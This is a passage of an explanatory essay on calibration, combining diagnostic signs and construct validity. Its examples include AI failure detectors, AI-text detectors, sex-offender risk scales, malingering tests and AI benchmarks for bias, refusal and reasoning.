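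A detector can look well calibrated on pooled data when its errors on different benchmarks cancel out. Suppose it assigns a 35 percent probability of failure to 100 cases on each of two benchmarks, and 60 cases on the first and 10 on the second are real failures. Across both benchmarks, 35 percent of the cases are failures, so the detector looks perfectly calibrated, but its probability is 25 points too low on the first and 25 points too high on the second. A developer who uses the detector to look for one kind of failure needs to know how well it is calibrated for that kind.

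Jev's calibration depended heavily on the kind of failure. The ECE was only 0.040 for jailbreaks, in which someone tricks a model into complying with a harmful request, but 0.546 for social bias. On the social bias benchmarks, Jev gave an average probability of 35 percent, while 90 percent of the cases were labeled as biased. The main reason seems to be that the question didn't match the label. The labels were based on differences between texts about people of different genders or races, which the general question did not describe well. On these benchmarks, the most confident tenth of Jev's decisions were all wrong.

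Jev's average probability was often far from the true base rate, so adjusting for the base rate seems the natural remedy. The researchers tried a standard method that needs no labelled cases. It starts with an assumed base rate and takes the average of the stated probabilities as a new estimate. It then adjusts every probability to the new estimate, takes the average again, and repeats until the numbers settle.

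The correction made the classifications worse, as measured by F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into one number between 0 and 1. The median F1 fell from 0.706 without the correction to 0.571 or 0.690 with it, depending on the base rate at the start. The lower figure is hardly better than the 0.568 that flagging every case would have given.

The social bias benchmarks suggest why. The true rate of bias is 90 percent, but if the method starts from an assumed rate of 50 percent and the average probability is 35 percent, it lowers its estimate of the rate and every probability with it. The method treats low scores as a sign that there are few positives, even when the scores are low because the detector is looking for the wrong thing.

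Choosing a new cut-off for each benchmark from ten labelled cases helped more, raising the median F1 to 0.793. Most of the gain came from a few benchmarks on which Jev ranked cases well but rarely gave a probability above 50 percent. On the eight benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels, the new cut-offs made the results slightly worse. A better cut-off also improves only the decisions, and the user still doesn't know what a probability of 30 percent from Jev means on a given benchmark.

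The study also shows why one measure of calibration is not enough. On 1,360 chatbot replies that people had rated for harmfulness, Guo and colleagues compared Jev with a scoring rubric applied by another model, GPT-4o-mini:

| | Jev | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (1 is best) | 0.971 | 0.929 |
| ECE (0 is best) | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| Brier score (0 is best) | 0.053 | 0.055 |
| Calibration slope (1 is best) | 1.20 | 0.34 |

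The rubric has the lower ECE, but its slope of 0.34 means that its high scores are much too high and its low scores much too low. Although its scores look like probabilities because they lie between 0 and 1, nobody designed the rubric to produce probabilities. It adds up marks for things like how specific a reply is, so the error is not surprising.

### How detectors of AI-written text choose a cut-off

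Detectors of AI-written text often report a probability but do not use it as one when classifying a document. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaLens*, built a detector that uses an outline of a document, rather than its wording, to judge whether the ideas came from an AI. They ran it on about 80,000 web documents that they assumed were written by people, and set the cut-off so that 1 percent of these would be classified as AI. In one of their examples the cut-off is 86.3 percent, so the detector classifies a document as human even if it reports an 80 percent probability of AI.

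This is a sensible way to deal with probabilities that may not be calibrated, because it controls the false positive rate directly and requires only human documents, which are plentiful. But it sets only the specificity. In tests on documents written entirely by people or entirely by AI, IdeaLens flagged 91.1 percent of the AI documents and 0.6 percent of the human ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 150. If one document in 100 is by an AI, only 61 percent of the flagged documents will be AI-written.

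The 1 percent also applies only to human documents like those used to set the cut-off. The same paper tested Pangram 4, a commercial detector that classifies text by its wording. It flagged 0.3 percent of fully human documents, but 54.6 percent of human essays after an AI had made minor corrections and 94.3 percent after an AI had rewritten them while keeping the content. IdeaLens flagged 0.5 percent of the corrected essays and 2.6 percent of the rewritten ones.

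Suppose 10,000 students write their own essays. Pangram 4 would flag about 30 if none of them used AI, and about 2,700 if half of them asked an AI to correct their grammar. Whether the 2,700 flags are mistakes depends on the hidden property. If the university forbids any AI editing, most of them are correct, but if it wants to know whether the students did their own thinking, nearly all of them are false positives. The university could not predict this from the detector's low error rate on unedited text.

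In August 2026, Pangram flagged an investor's opinion piece in the *Wall Street Journal* as 100 percent AI-generated. He replied that of course he had used AI, and the editor defended the piece on the grounds that the opinion was really his. IdeaLens, which is supposed to judge whether a document's ideas came from a person or an AI, gave a 98.3 percent probability that they came from an AI. Rajendhran and colleagues say that this is not direct evidence of how he wrote the piece. Caution is warranted because they had no large collection of documents with known sources of ideas, so they trained IdeaLens on Pangram's labels for wording and assumed that the ideas and the words in each document had the same source. That assumption is false when a person develops an argument and has an AI write it up. IdeaLens did well on experiments designed to separate ideas from wording, but those results don't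 show that 98.3 percent is a calibrated probability for newspaper columns.

### The same score, different rates of reoffending

Static-99R is a scale for estimating how likely a man convicted of a sexual offence is to commit another. An evaluator scores ten facts about him, such as his age, his earlier convictions and whether any victim was a stranger, and the total runs from −3 to 12. The evaluator then looks up what proportion of men with that total reoffended in earlier studies and reports it as a probability. Courts may use that probability in deciding whether to keep the man locked up.

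Helmus, Hanson and colleagues (2012) found that the absolute recidivism rates predicted by Static-99R and Static-2002R, two tools for assessing sex offenders' risk, vary across samples. The tools' ability to rank offenders was more consistent. On the calibration plot, the line moves up or down from one sample to another, but its slope stays roughly the same. If the odds of reoffending at every score are two and a half times as high in one sample as in another, a score that means a 10 percent chance of reoffending in the lower-risk sample means a 22 percent chance in the higher-risk one.

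One likely reason is selection. If officials send the men who worry them most to a special programme, those men probably have other risk factors that the scale does not count. The scale's developers publish separate tables for routine and high-risk samples, which helps, but the evaluator must decide which group a man belongs to, and that choice can change his probability as much as a difference of several points on the scale would. The tables count only new charges or convictions, so they miss offences that nobody reported.

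Medical models have the same trouble. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe a study of EuroSCORE, which predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery, in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland:

| | Start of the study (2001) | End of the study (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk of death | 5.6% | 7.6% |
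| Patients who died | 4.1% | 2.8% |

The predictions went from being too high by a factor of about 1.4 to being too high by a factor of 2.7. Patients became older and sicker, which raised their scores, while surgery apparently became safer. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no clear decline, so the model still ranked patients about as well as before. Prediction errors can differ just as much between places. When researchers tested a model of deaths from COVID-19 in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries, they estimated that the number of deaths in a new group could be from a quarter of the predicted number to nearly twice that number.

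### Does a group's rate apply to one person?

Suppose the right table for a man gives 30 percent, and the figure is accurate for men like him. Some critics say we still learn almost nothing about him from it. Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) argued this in *Precision of actuarial risk assessment instruments*, which examined Static-99 (an earlier version of the scale) and a similar scale for violence.

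They used a standard formula for the margin of error of a percentage. If 30 of 100 men with the same score reoffend, the formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 22 to 40 percent for the group's rate. To get an interval for one man, they entered a group size of one, which gives 2 to 90 percent when the rate is 30 percent. They concluded that the estimates for individuals were so imprecise as to be virtually meaningless.

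The statisticians Imrey and Dawid (2015) replied in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* that these arguments were seriously mistaken and should play no part in the debate. They are right about the calculation. The formula measures how precisely a sample estimates a rate, and the sample here is 100 men, so entering a group size of one discards the data on 99 of them. If a coin had come up heads in half of 10,000 tosses, the same method would give an interval of 5 to 95 percent for the next toss, even though the earlier tosses show that the chance of heads is very close to 50 percent. If the argument were sound, it would also rule out telling a patient the risks of an operation.

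Part of the disagreement comes from confusing an uncertain outcome with an uncertain probability. Nobody knows whether the man will reoffend, and 30 percent expresses that uncertainty. This doesn't mean his probability could just as well be 5 or 85 percent.

But the critics are right that 30 percent is not a fact about this man in the way his height is. Suppose 50 of the 100 men finished a treatment programme and 5 of them reoffended, while 25 of the 50 who did not finish it reoffended. An evaluator who says 30 percent for everyone is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who says 10 percent for the men who finished and 50 percent for the others. Both pass every check in this section, yet they give the same man different probabilities, and the second evaluator knows more. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) call a model strongly calibrated if its probabilities are right for every possible combination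 of the characteristics it uses, which they consider a utopian goal. Even a strongly calibrated model would not account for characteristics it doesn't measure.

So a group's rate does apply to a member of the group, as the best estimate for someone who knows only that he belongs to it. Whether it is fair to detain a man because of what others with his score have done is a moral question that statistics can't settle. The stronger objection to a Static-99R figure is that it may come from the wrong group, and Helmus and colleagues' results show that this is a real risk. Someone who thinks 30 percent is wrong for a particular man needs to identify something about him that the score leaves out, such as treatment he has finished, and give evidence of how much it changes the rate.

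## How should several signs on a checklist be combined?

Many checklists give one point for each sign and add up the points. A driver who shows four of six signs gets the same score whichever four they are. This assumes that every sign deserves the same weight and that each one adds new information.

Adding up points can give exactly the right answer if each sign has the right number of points, because Bayes' rule multiplies odds by likelihood ratios and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. For independent signs, the points should be proportional to the logarithm of the sign's diagnostic odds ratio (its positive likelihood ratio divided by its negative one). Suppose one sign appears in 60 percent of people with the property and 20 percent of people without it, and another appears in 30 percent and 1 percent. Their diagnostic odds ratios are 6 and about 42, so the second sign should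 get about twice as many points, even though fewer people with the property show it.

Unequal weights are fairly easy to fix. Signs that repeat one another cause more trouble, because they can make weak evidence look strong.

### Three signs, or one sign three times

Suppose each of three signs appears in 60 percent of people with the property and 20 percent of those without it, a likelihood ratio of 3. The base rate is 10 percent, and someone shows all three signs. If the signs are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply:

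- odds after = 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3
- probability = 3/4 = 75 percent

If the three signs always appear together, the second and third add nothing:

- odds after = 1/9 × 3 = 1/3
- probability = (1/3)/(4/3) = 25 percent

In between, each sign counts for less than the last. Suppose that among people who show the first sign, the second appears in 80 percent of those with the property and 50 percent of those without it. Its likelihood ratio is then 1.6 instead of 3. If the third sign has a ratio of 1.2 among people who show the first two, the combined ratio is 3 × 1.6 × 1.2 = 5.8, and the probability of having the property is 39 percent.

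"Independent" here means that the three signs don't tend to appear together among people who all have the property, or among people who all lack it. If they do in either group, the signs are conditionally dependent. For example, a bad knee could make a sober driver fail both the walk and turn and the one-leg stand. In a mixed group, the signs will tend to appear together because the property causes all of them, and that does no harm.

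Dependence can also arise among people who have the property. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that a second test may then catch more of the cases the first test caught and fewer of those it missed. This makes a double positive more common among infected people, which raises its likelihood ratio. Dependence among healthy people lowers the ratio, and this effect is often larger because false positives start out rare. In the example, complete overlap raises the share of people showing all three signs from 22 to 60 percent among those with the property, and from 0.8 to 20 percent, a 25-fold increase, among those without it.

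Real tests vary in how much they overlap. *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* compared five tests for a serious bacterial infection. If the tests had been conditionally independent, about 49 patients should have tested positive on all five, but 69 did. *Optimising classification of Parkinson's disease* checked for overlap between measures such as a smell test and a sleep questionnaire, separately in patients and in healthy people. The correlations between their likelihood ratios ranged from −0.03 to 0.07, so the researchers multiplied the ratios.

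The sleep questionnaire still added little, since a sign can be independent of the others but too weak to help much. With the combined measures set to detect 80 percent of patients, adding the questionnaire lowered the false positive rate from 3.6 to 3.0 percent. At 90 percent detection, the rate rose slightly, from 6.4 to 6.7 percent.

### When one failure out of several is enough

Some people combine tests by calling a case positive if any one test is positive. This is a mistake because it ignores all the tests that the person passed. Suppose a clinic gives five independent tests, each with a false positive rate of 10 percent. The chance that an unaffected person passes all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so the clinic will flag about 41 percent of unaffected people.

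If each test also catches half of the affected people, the possible rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Unaffected people flagged | Affected people flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the only test given | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Fails at least one of five | 41% | 97% | 2.4 |
| Fails at least two of five | 8% | 81% | 10 |
| Fails at least three of five | 0.9% | 50% | 58 |

Giving five tests and counting any one failure as a positive result produces weaker evidence than giving one test. As with the roadside tests, this may still be reasonable if a better test follows. Requiring two failures catches more true cases than a single test and produces fewer false positives, which explains why the rule is popular. But the 8 percent false positive rate holds only for five independent tests.

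### Tests for feigned impairment

Neuropsychologists have argued for years about this rule. Someone claiming compensation for a head injury may take memory and concentration tests, and could do badly on purpose. *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) defines malingering as intentionally falsifying or exaggerating symptoms for secondary gain, such as money. To detect it, neuropsychologists use performance validity tests, which are meant to be easy even for people with real impairments. Some are separate tasks, and others are scores taken from the ordinary memory and attention tests. Many neuropsychologists treat two failures as a sign that the whole assessment is invalid.

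Early calculations assumed that the tests were independent. Boone and Lu (2003) put the chance that an honest person would fail six tests, each with a 10 percent false positive rate, at "one in a million", as quoted in *Cumulative False Positive Rates Given Multiple Performance Validity Tests* (Bilder, Sugar and Hellemann, 2014). In 2008, Glenn Larrabee proposed multiplying the likelihood ratios of different tests to get an overall probability that someone's performance was invalid. *Using Likelihood Ratios to Detect Invalid Performance with Performance Validity Measures* (Meyers, Miller and colleagues, 2014) applied his method to 11 measures in 255 people and concluded that two or three measures together could identify invalid performance very reliably.

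Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if the calculation includes the tests that the person passed. Suppose that 40 percent of claimants are feigning, and that each test catches half of them and has a false positive rate of 10 percent. A fail has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a pass has a ratio of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. If a claimant takes two tests and fails both, the chance that she is feigning is 94 percent. If she fails two of five, it is 74 percent, and if she fails two of seven, it is 47 percent, not much higher than the initial 40 percent. An expert who reports only the two failures would give 94 percent in all three cases.

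These figures still assume independence. Berthelson, Mulchan and colleagues (2013), in *False positive diagnosis of malingering*, collected 407 correlations between such tests from 22 samples of people who were making a normal effort. The average was 0.31. They then simulated what would happen if each test had a false positive rate of 15 percent:

| Tests given | Honest people who fail at least two | Failures needed to keep false positives at 10% or less |
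|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 3 |
| 10 | 38% | 5 |

With ten tests, most of the problem comes from the number of tests, not the correlation between them. If the tests were independent, 46 percent of honest people would fail at least two, even more than when the tests are correlated. Correlation concentrates failures in the same people, so fewer honest people fail one or two tests and more fail many. An expert who assumed independence would therefore be most overconfident about the claimants who failed the most tests. In Bilder and colleagues' comparison, each test has a false positive rate of 10 percent. If the tests were independent, 1 honest person in 100,000 would fail all five tests, but in the simulation about 1 in 500 does.

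### How often honest patients fail

Two replies defended the two-failure rule with data from real patients. Larrabee (2014), in *False-Positive Rates Associated with the Use of Multiple Performance and Symptom Validity*, objected that the simulation assumed scores followed a bell curve. On real validity tests, nearly every honest patient scores close to the maximum. Davis and Millis (2014), in *Examination of performance validity test failure in relation to number of tests*, studied 158 outpatients and found no significant relationship between how many tests patients took and how many they failed. They also reported that patients with no incentive to feign failed less often than the simulation predicted.

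Bilder and colleagues put the predictions and the data side by side. This table shows the share of presumably honest patients who failed at least two tests:

| Tests given | Predicted if independent | Predicted by the simulation | Larrabee's patients | Davis and Millis's patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 12% | 6% | too few |
| 7 | 15% | 18% | 11% | 15% |
| 8 | 19% | 20% | no data | 15% |

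The real rates are somewhat lower than predicted, so Larrabee is partly right about the simulation. But they rise with the number of tests, and with seven or eight tests they exceed the 10 percent that both sides treat as the limit. Davis and Millis's groups were small, but among all their patients who took six, seven or eight tests, nine of 79 failed at least two, almost exactly as the simulation predicts.

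Davis and Millis's finding that the number of tests made no significant difference is weak evidence that it makes none. Their best estimate was that each extra test raises the number of failures by 20 percent, so six extra tests would nearly triple it. Their study was probably too small to detect even an effect of that size. It also found no significant effect of being involved in a legal case, even though that is supposed to give people a reason to feign.

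The choice of patients matters at least as much as the choice of model. Larrabee's tests had an average correlation of 0.06, lower than in any of the 22 samples that Berthelson and colleagues collected. Another study he cited to support the rule left out the 38 percent of its patients with an IQ below 80. Even so, 14 percent of its patients with IQs of 80 to 89 were false positives. A third study excluded people from its honest group if they failed two or more validity tests, then counted how often the rest failed other validity tests. When the tests are correlated, this removes the honest people most likely to fail the others.

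Education has a similar effect. In Davis and Millis's model, 15 percent of honest patients with 14 years of education fail at least two of eight tests, compared with 22 percent of those with 12 years. The Kentucky practice described in *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* assessed 1,300 people and counted three or more failed scales as a sign of malingering. People without a college education had about twice the odds of malingering by this measure. They may feign more often, but the tests may also be harder for them, and counting failures cannot separate the two explanations.

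In a second paper, Larrabee (2014) argued that a criterion of two failures on up to seven tests keeps the false positive rate close to 10 percent, and in most cases below it. He also advised stricter criteria for patients with conditions such as schizophrenia or severe brain injury. The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow and concerns patients without such conditions who take five to seven tests. Neither side offers much support for a rule that ignores both the number of tests and the kind of patient.

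Later results are mixed. *Performance validity in older adults* (2018) did not find the high false positive rates that the simulation predicts, but Erdodi (2023), in *Cutoff Elasticity in Multivariate Models of Performance Validity Assessment*, found them in 100 patients with brain injuries. With nine or more tests, the two-failure rule wrongly flagged 21 to 24 percent of patients. Requiring four failures wrongly flagged 4 to 10 percent, even with 13 tests. He concluded that using many tests is fine as long as the cut-off is strict enough. The arithmetic seems to support this, but he used two other validity tests to decide who was honest, so his study can't identify honest patients who fail every kind of validity test.

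A stricter rule also misses more cases of invalid performance. *Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population* points out that clinicians who miss these cases may diagnose an impairment that isn't there and give useless or harmful treatment.

### Three ways to allow for overlap

The simplest remedy is to record how often each total score occurs in people with the property and in people without it, as in the first section's table for drivers with four, five or six signs. The likelihood ratio for each total then already accounts for any overlap between the signs. This requires a study in which everyone took the whole checklist and had the reference standard, with enough people at each total. High totals are the hardest to get enough data for, because few unaffected people reach them. The table also becomes unreliable if someone adds a test or swaps one for another. For validity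 tests, Bilder and colleagues recommend such data, collected on the same combination of tests in people like the one being assessed.

Counting the signs gives each one equal weight, and a table of every possible combination quickly becomes too big. Five signs have 32 combinations and ten have 1,024. A fitted model, such as logistic regression, estimates a weight for each sign and adds up the weights of those present. Because it estimates the weights together, it can avoid counting the same evidence twice. If two signs always appear together, the model gives the pair about as much weight as one of them would get alone. But a basic model assumes that a sign's weight doesn't depend on which other signs are present, which may be wrong.

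Fitting weights requires individual records, and small samples lead to overfitting, in which the weights reflect accidents of the sample. If researchers scored 20 people on 20 signs that were really coin tosses, they could nearly always find weights that classified all 20 people correctly. In a new group where half the people have the property, those weights would be right about half the time. A study with 30 affected people and 12 signs has the same problem, though it is less obvious. Researchers can limit overfitting by using fewer signs or pulling the weights towards zero, and they should test the result on people whose records weren't used in the fitting. When data are very scarce, giving each sign one point may work better than fitting weights, because the points don't depend on the sample.

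The third remedy is a joint model, which describes how the signs occur together in each group:

probability of all three signs = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two)

*Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* uses a joint model because multiplying the separate probabilities gives wrong answers when tests are dependent. A joint model can give a probability for any combination of results, even if some tests are missing, and its base rate is easy to change. It also requires the most numbers to be estimated. For five signs, a model that assumes independence needs 10 numbers, a sensitivity and a false positive rate for each sign, while a full joint model needs 62. Most researchers have too little data for that, so they have to simplify. Berthelson and colleagues, for example, assumed the same correlation between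 every pair of tests, although some pairs fail together much more often than others.

Often an evaluator has none of these and knows only the published likelihood ratio of each sign. *Honey authenticity*, which discusses laboratory evidence that honey is mislabeled, suggests the cautious approach of counting only one of two findings if they are probably strongly correlated. Counting only one of the three signs above would give 25 percent, instead of the 75 percent from counting all three. The true figure could be anywhere between, and an evaluator who can't say how much the signs overlap has no good reason to report 75 percent.

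## What can a score show when no one can check the hidden property?

A breath test can settle whether a driver is over the limit, and a diagnostic interview is a reasonable check on a depression questionnaire. Many properties have no such check. Nobody has an independent way to establish whether an AI model can reason, has a general tendency to refuse harmful requests, or is conscious. Without a reference standard, researchers can't sort cases into those with the property and those without it, so they can't measure a test's sensitivity or specificity directly. They then have no likelihood ratio to put into Bayes' rule.

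Researchers can estimate the error rates from how often several imperfect tests agree, or instead ask whether the score measures what its name suggests.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

A latent class model assumes that everyone tested belongs to one of two hidden groups, those with the property and those without it. Fitting the model means finding the base rate, sensitivities and specificities that best explain the pattern of results.

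Estimating the accuracy of tests when no one can check the hidden property requires at least as many independent numbers as unknowns. If one group of people takes two tests, there are four possible combinations of results, whose shares must add up to 100 percent, so they supply three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns: each test's sensitivity and specificity, and the group's base rate. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that researchers can solve the problem by giving both tests to two groups with different base rates. That supplies six numbers for six unknowns, provided each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups. Giving three tests to a single group also works, because it supplies seven numbers for seven unknowns.

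The spectrum effect is a reason to doubt that error rates stay the same between groups. The basic model also assumes that the tests make independent errors, and the answer can be badly wrong if they don't. Suppose 1,000 people take three balance tests for drunkenness. Of these, 200 are drunk, and each test independently catches 80 percent of them. Another 80 are sober but have a bad knee, which makes them fail all three tests. The other 720 pass everything. The researchers see only the results: 182 people fail all three tests, 77 fail two, 19 fail one and 722 pass all three. A latent class model that assumes independent errors would reach these conclusions:

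| | Truth | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of drunkenness | 20% | 27% |
| Sensitivity of each test | 80% | 88% |
| Specificity of each test | 90% | 99.6% |
| Likelihood ratio of failing a test | 8 | about 225 |
| Chance that someone who fails a test is drunk | 67% | 99% |

The estimates reproduce the observed counts, so the researchers can't detect the error from the fit. The group the model identifies is people who are bad at balance tests, for whatever reason, and the researchers have labelled it "drunk".

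With more tests, the data contain more numbers than the model needs, and researchers can use the extra ones to detect overlap, as they did for the five melioidosis tests. They can then include the overlap in the model. But different kinds of overlap can fit the same data about equally well and imply different error rates, so the estimates still depend partly on which kind researchers assume.

### Construct validity

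Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the property the test is supposed to measure. For a depression questionnaire, that support starts with a theory of what depression is and why it would affect the answers. The questions must also cover every main part of depression. A questionnaire that asked about sleep and appetite but never about mood would leave out most of what people mean by the word.

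The scores should then agree closely with other measures of depression (convergent validity) and less closely with measures of other things, such as physical illness (discriminant validity). The second check matters because a questionnaire that mostly detected exhaustion might agree very well with other questionnaires that had the same fault.

In 2004, Borsboom and two colleagues proposed the stricter condition that a test measures a property only if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Children's shoe size predicts their reading ability well, because both increase with age. But learning to read doesn't make feet grow, so shoe size doesn't measure reading ability.

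Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, contrast Borsboom's account with Michael Kane's, in which validity belongs to the conclusion that someone draws from a score, not to the test itself. Researchers state the conclusion, list what would have to be true for it to follow, collect evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard Kane's account of how to justify a claim about measurement as complementary to Borsboom's account of what measurement is.

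Few AI benchmarks come with much evidence of either kind. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that very few evaluate capabilities rigorously. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16 percent of the articles in that review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### What 56 AI benchmarks measure

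In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues applied convergent and discriminant validity to 56 benchmarks. They ranked 53 models on each benchmark and checked which rankings agreed. They grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured, with 17 for capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning and 39 for safety properties such as bias and refusal. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four on which answer formatting distorted the scores, leaving 48.

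Capability benchmarks did well on convergence, since benchmarks of the same capability ranked the models similarly. But reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with one another, so a high reasoning score may show little more than general capability.

Many safety benchmarks failed the first check. Two benchmarks for refusal, or two for bias, often ranked the models in unrelated or even opposite orders. Desai and colleagues say this doesn't prove the benchmarks are badly made, because a word like "bias" may cover several unrelated things. If it does, a single bias score is hard to interpret.

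Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject. When the researchers distinguished only between benchmarks that use an AI judge and those that don't, a shared subject no longer predicted agreement. The AI judge may be making benchmarks agree for a reason unrelated to the property.

BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, is the clearest case of a misleading name. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, with a difference in correlation of 0.15 (95 percent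 confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ is often the only bias benchmark developers report when they release a commercial model, so readers could easily mistake better reasoning for less bias.

Over-refusal benchmarks, which measure how often a model turns down harmless requests, did better. Researchers introduced them because refusal benchmarks can't detect that fault. As intended, models that scored well on one kind tended to score badly on the other. OR-Bench agreed much more closely with other over-refusal benchmarks than with any type of capability benchmark.

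### Several tendencies behind one refusal score

Refusing harmful requests is a good candidate for a real property, because developers train models to do it. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) looked for it in HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard. Four of its datasets might measure harmful refusal, but on three of them nearly every model passed nearly every item. That left HarmBench, with results for 81 models on 398 items.

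HarmBench has three types of item: direct harmful requests, harmful requests placed in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. If a single tendency to refuse produced all the results, one number per AI model, together with the difficulty of each item, should be enough to predict which items the model passes. The researchers hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them with statistical models that gave each AI model either one number or several.

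Three numbers, one for each type of item, worked better than one. The three-number model typically assigned a probability of 77 percent to what actually happened, compared with 72 percent for the best single-number model. These percentages are converted from the study's prediction errors. Seven numbers, one for each area of harm, were hardly better than three.

Much of the difference came from the copyright items. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with recognising a dangerous request. Without those items, the corresponding figures were 76 percent with two numbers and 75 with one. Two numbers still did better than one in all five rounds of testing, but the gain was small, and a model's tendency to refuse direct requests was closely related to its tendency to refuse requests in scenarios (a correlation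 of 0.79). The audit gives good reason not to treat the full HarmBench score as a measure of one thing, but much weaker reason to doubt that models have a fairly general tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

Combining different tendencies in one score can also distort comparisons between developers. If one company's models are strict about song lyrics and another's are strict about hacking, the companies will look different on individual items even when their total refusal scores match. Stewart and colleagues found such differences between OpenAI and Anthropic models on 13 items. After they matched models separately on each type of item, a difference remained on only one item. But with only 21 models from one company and 11 from the other, they could not rule out real differences in particular areas.

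The audit addressed only the first half of Borsboom's condition, whether a single property exists behind the scores, and did not test what causes the scores. Two AI judges decided what counted as a refusal, so some of the patterns may reflect the judges' decisions.

### Capability, size and training

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) suggests that when many benchmarks agree, the common factor in their scores may often stand in for model size, even though a common ability is the most obvious explanation. Bigger models, which have more adjustable parameters, do better at almost everything. In a standard statistical analysis of 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard, one dominant factor explained 72 percent of the variation the tasks had in common. Model size could account for 47 percent of the differences between models on that factor.

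Kearns proposed a structured capabilities model, in which a language model's size influences several capabilities, and these influence its scores. Two large factors explained 41 and 36 percent of the shared variation. After a penalty for complexity, the structured model fitted the data better than the comparable model without size.

But two results weaken the evidence for this model. The dominant factor also disappeared in a version without size, as long as the analysis allowed for scores levelling off near the top and bottom, which suggests that this adjustment removed it. The structured model predicted scores on unseen tasks better than a rival method (an average squared error of 1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70 percent of it came from one of the 19 tasks. Kearns is probably right that researchers should separate size from capability,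 but it is not yet clear that this model does so.

How developers train a system also affects what its score means. In *Measuring the Ruler* (2026), Schmon argued that a benchmark's validity depends on the system it is used to test. School mathematics problems may test reasoning well in a child who has never seen them but poorly in a model trained on thousands of similar problems. This resembles the spectrum effect in medicine, where a test's accuracy varies between groups of patients.

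Schmon therefore treats saturation, when the best systems' scores bunch together, as evidence about validity and not just a sign that the field needs harder questions. Saturation is common. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) reports that the top models on Math-500, a mathematics benchmark, were one percentage point apart, less than a third of the statistical uncertainty in the comparison. But saturation alone can't show whether models have mastered the subject or only learned to do well on the test.

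If Schmon's argument is taken strictly, researchers would have to validate every benchmark again for every new model, which nobody could keep up with. Revalidating only when training methods change substantially may be enough. Desai and colleagues found similar patterns in models released before and after October 2024, so at least some findings about validity hold for more than one generation of models.

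How much validation is needed also depends on the claim. Paul, in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, points out that a ranking needs only consistent scores, whereas a claim about capability must hold beyond the benchmark. On a successor to the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, scores dropped from 93.9 to 77.8 percent, but the order of the models stayed the same. The successor may simply be harder. Either way, someone could have relied on the original ranking to choose between the models, but not on 93.9 percent as a general success rate at programming.

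### A place on a scale is not a probability

Even a valid measure of refusal or reasoning need not say how likely it is that a model has a property. Most of these studies use models that place each system on a scale. In the simplest version of item response theory, the method behind the HarmBench audit, the chance of passing an item depends on the difference between the system's ability and the item's difficulty:

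chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A system with an ability of 1 has a 73 percent chance of passing an item with a difficulty of 0 and a 12 percent chance of passing one with a difficulty of 3. Both figures are probabilities of passing a single item, not the probability that the system "can reason".

To get that probability, someone has to decide how much ability counts as being able to reason, because the right threshold can't be worked out from the scores. Suppose the estimated ability is 1, with a standard error of 0.5. The chance that the system is above the threshold is roughly 16 percent if the threshold is 1.5, and 84 percent if it is 0.5.

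*Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) describes an alternative, the cognitive diagnostic model, which treats a skill such as subtraction as either mastered or not. A system with the skill sometimes slips and gives a wrong answer, and a system without it sometimes guesses correctly. If the slip rate is 10 percent and the guess rate is 20 percent, a correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5.

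This model gives a probability of mastery because it is a latent class model under another name. Its sensitivity is one minus the slip rate, and its false positive rate is the guess rate. It therefore needs a base rate, and someone still has to find out how often systems slip and guess. Jo and Wilson add that such models usually treat errors as random. That may be reasonable for people, but an AI model's errors can depend systematically on the question's wording.

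### Checklists for AI consciousness

Consciousness here means having subjective experience, so that there is something it is like to be the system. Butlin, Long and colleagues published the best-known checklist for it in 2023. They took properties from scientific theories of consciousness and asked which AI systems have them. One indicator property is a global workspace, a central store whose contents are available to many specialised parts of the system. They treat a system with more of these properties as a stronger candidate for consciousness, but the checklist does not give a probability.

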